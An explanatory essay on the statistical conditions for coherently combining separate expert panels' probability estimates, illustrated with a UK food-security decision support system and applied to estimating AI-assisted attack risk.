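Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017) add in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* that the panels must agree on "who is expert about what". Everyone must be willing to adopt the designated panel's beliefs on its subject. This could be the hardest requirement to meet for AI risk. Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and neither group adopted the other's estimates.

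### Four conditions

Leonelli, Barons and Smith prove in *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (2018) that, once the panels agree on the structure, four further conditions are enough for their separate judgements to be combined. In the table, θᵢ stands for the unknown quantities that panel i estimates and θ₋ᵢ for those of the other panels. S is the evidence that everyone shares, Eᵢ is the evidence panel i uses for its own quantities, E is all the panels' own evidence together, and A is all the evidence the panels have agreed to admit. X ⊥ Y | Z means that X provides no further information about Y to someone who already knows Z.

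| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Delegable | A ⊥ θ \| S, E | Nobody holds back admitted evidence that would improve another panel's estimate |
| Separately informed | Eᵢ ⊥ θ₋ᵢ \| S, θᵢ | A panel's own evidence bears only on its own quantities |
| Cutting | E ⊥ θᵢ \| S, Eᵢ, θ₋ᵢ | No other panel has used evidence that this panel would also want |
| Commonly separated | θ₁, θ₂, … independent given S | Given what everyone knows, learning one panel's quantities wouldn't change anyone's view of another's |

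The proof adds evidence in stages. Common separation makes the panels' quantities independent given the shared evidence. The quantities stay independent when one panel adds its own evidence, because the panels are separately informed, and when the other panels add theirs, because the system is cutting. Delegability means no other evidence remains that could link them. The decision maker can then use each panel's estimates as they stand, and each panel can update its own without consulting the others.

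Each condition can fail in a food model:

- Delegability fails if the crop experts hear that a port is about to close and don't tell the supply panel. Panels that cooperate can avoid this by passing such news on.
- Panels aren't separately informed if the nutrition panel uses hospital admissions to estimate how often underfed people fall ill. Admissions also depend on how many people are underfed, which is another panel's question.
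- Cutting fails if the income panel and the diet panel each use data from a survey that reached too few poor families. Anyone who learned what people really eat could work out the survey's bias from the diet panel's data, and the income panel would then want to correct its own estimate.
- Common separation fails if food costs and household budgets both depend on an oil price that isn't in the model.

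Modellers can solve the oil price problem by adding the price to the model, having one panel estimate it, and asking the other panels for their estimates at each possible price. Barons and colleagues recommend the same for floods, which can disrupt both food growing and food distribution.

### Two panels and a batch of poisoned food

Leonelli and colleagues show what can go wrong with a small example. One panel estimates how often food becomes poisonous, and another how often food gets past the inspectors. A test of 100 batches gives these results:

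| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Poisonous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

(The paper labels the second variable as contamination being detected, but the calculation measures public exposure only if it means that the batch passed.)

Each panel sees only its own totals. Half the batches are poisonous and half pass, so multiplying the two estimates gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that a batch is poisonous and reaches the public. Someone who sees the whole table knows that this happened to 5 batches in 100, so they would estimate the chance at about 0.05.

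The panels had agreed that a batch's chance of passing doesn't depend on whether it is poisonous, but in the full table inspectors pass 90% of safe batches and only 10% of poisonous ones. Applying the original assumption to the full table would still give 0.25, because only the totals would matter. The inspection panel should instead estimate the chance that a *poisonous* batch passes. The chance that a batch is poisonous and passes is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

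An AI company's overall refusal rate is a total of the same kind. A risk model needs the refusal rate for dangerous requests from people trying to bypass the safeguards.

### New evidence has to divide between the panels

Panels that start out coherent can lose coherence as they learn. Leonelli and colleagues prove that they keep it only if the likelihood, which is the probability of the new data for each possible value of the unknowns, splits into one factor per panel:

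likelihood(θ₁, θ₂, …) = likelihood₁(θ₁) × likelihood₂(θ₂) × …

The reanalysis of Active Site's cloning task provides data that split. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. If p is the chance of a workable plan and q the chance of carrying it out, the likelihood is proportional to

p²⁹(1 − p)³¹ × q¹²(1 − q)¹⁷

AI evaluators can update p from the first part and virologists can update q from the second. If the researchers had reported only that 12 of 60 people succeeded with a workable plan, the data would depend only on the product p × q. A p of 0.4 with a q of 0.5 would fit the data as well as a p of 0.8 with a q of 0.25, so neither panel could update alone. Trials are much more useful to a divided model if they record how many people reach and complete each stage.

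A year without an AI-assisted attack is evidence about the whole chain, and it also can't be divided among the panels. If five panels each halve their estimates because of that year, the combined estimate falls by a factor of 32. The analyst should use such evidence once, to adjust or check the final result.

### When every panel depends on AI capability

In an AI risk model, AI capability takes the place of the oil price. Suppose a future AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. One panel estimates the chance that an attacker gets a workable plan, and another estimates the chance that an attacker who has such a plan carries it out.

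| | Strong AI | Weak AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a workable plan | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Carries it out | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Multiplying the panels' averages gives 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, but the right answer is 0.21. The missing 0.06 is the covariance, which measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together:

E(θ₁θ₂) = E(θ₁) × E(θ₂) + Cov(θ₁, θ₂) = 0.15 + 0.06

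The second panel could in principle have corrected for this. The chance that an attacker with a workable plan had strong AI is 0.8, so the correct conditional probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, which gives 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21. But to calculate this, the second panel would need to know the first panel's answers for strong and weak AI.

It is simpler for every panel to give a separate estimate for each level of capability. The analyst then multiplies the panels' estimates within each level and averages the results across levels. SaferAI's method already includes estimates of most parameters at several levels, which are tied to benchmark scores.

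The error grows with the length of the chain. If each of five steps has a probability of 0.8 with strong AI and 0.2 with weak AI, multiplying the averages gives 0.03, while the right answer is 0.16. A shared unknown can also make the estimate too high. If strong AI helped the police so much that the chance of carrying out the plan was 0.1 with strong AI and 0.5 with weak AI, the averages would still give 0.15, but the right answer would be 0.09.

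Separate answers also make updating easier. If new tests raise the chance of strong AI from 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 0.36, and nobody has to consult the two panels again.

Broad levels don't remove all the dependence between the two steps. Suppose half of strong systems have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the steps, and the other half have 0.7 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.40, but the correct joint probability for strong AI is 0.42. That error is small enough to accept. Finer levels would reduce it, but experts would have to answer more questions. Even two shared unknowns with three levels each would require nine answers per node.

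The expected total damage from cyberattacks and epidemics is the sum of the two expected damages, even if both depend on AI capability. But that shared dependence matters when estimating how likely the total is to exceed some limit, because strong AI could make both kinds of damage worse in the same year.

### Where AI models are likely to break the conditions

When a company releases a surprisingly capable AI system, every panel will be tempted to raise its estimates. If the panels have given estimates for fixed levels of capability, the release should mainly change the probability of each level. In the example above, that change alone raised the total to 0.36. If both panels also raised all their conditional estimates by a fifth, the total would reach 0.52. An analyst can ask the panels to justify any such increase with evidence beyond the news of the release.

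Shared benchmarks cause a subtler problem. If a test's questions have leaked into the training data, its scores overstate what an AI system can do, and every panel that relies on them will make the same mistake. Asking panels for a separate estimate at each score doesn't help, because they all remain uncertain about what a score means. One panel should estimate how scores translate into practical ability, and the others should give estimates for each level of that ability.

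An expert who sits on two panels can bring the same evidence to both. For example, someone who has seen a company's unpublished test results might raise both panels' estimates without the other members knowing why. Secrecy can also break delegability, since company employees and cleared intelligence analysts may be unable to share what they know.

Leonelli and colleagues recommend that panels agree in advance on what evidence to admit, much as Cochrane reviews of medical treatments set standards for the studies they include. Panels can still use excluded evidence to check the results. These standards delay the use of new findings. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* gives the example of an unpublished study suggesting that forecasts of cancer after Chernobyl were far too high, which a panel might find convincing but couldn't yet admit.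 Waiting for scientific acceptance would leave an AI model months out of date, so AI panels might do better with a dated file of evidence that every panel can read, including preliminary results.

### How the food system worked in practice

The researchers grouped the 16 variables in the food project's diagram into nine panels, according to who held the relevant data. An economics panel informed an oil and energy panel, whose estimates fed into both food costs and living costs. Only one panel therefore estimated the oil price, as the theory requires.

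But Barons and colleagues used statistical models instead of convening the nine panels. The models were based on public data from 2008 to 2018, only 11 yearly observations. The weather panel was supposed to inform the food supply panel, yet the published equation for food production contains no weather variable. The project therefore demonstrated the calculation but didn't test whether real panels would meet the four conditions.

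The 2020 preprint, *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, scored five scenarios on malnutrition and on the share of pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. Lower scores are better:

| Scenario | Score |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.240 |
| Food costs rise by 25% | 0.281 |
| Food costs fall by 25% | 0.209 |
| Food costs fall by 15% and household income rises by 15% | 0.223 |
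| Output of food production falls by 25% | 0.216 |

The published version changed the education measure and re-estimated the model, so these scores are only illustrative. The last score is odd, because producing less food seems to help more than making food cheaper and raising incomes together. The preprint describes the output variable as "related to prices", so the scenario may represent lower producer prices. That would explain the score, but a councillor who read only the label could draw the opposite conclusion.

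A later project consulted policymakers, front-line workers and people with experience of food insecurity in Warwickshire and in Victoria, Australia. Monash University says the project's eventual aim is an integrated decision support system.

A working system that met all four conditions would be coherent but not necessarily accurate, because the theorem takes each panel's beliefs as given. An analyst could coherently combine the virologists' forecast for the laboratory trial with perfect answers from every other panel and still overstate the baseline risk from beginners by a factor of about 4.5. Finding such an error requires seed questions or a trial.
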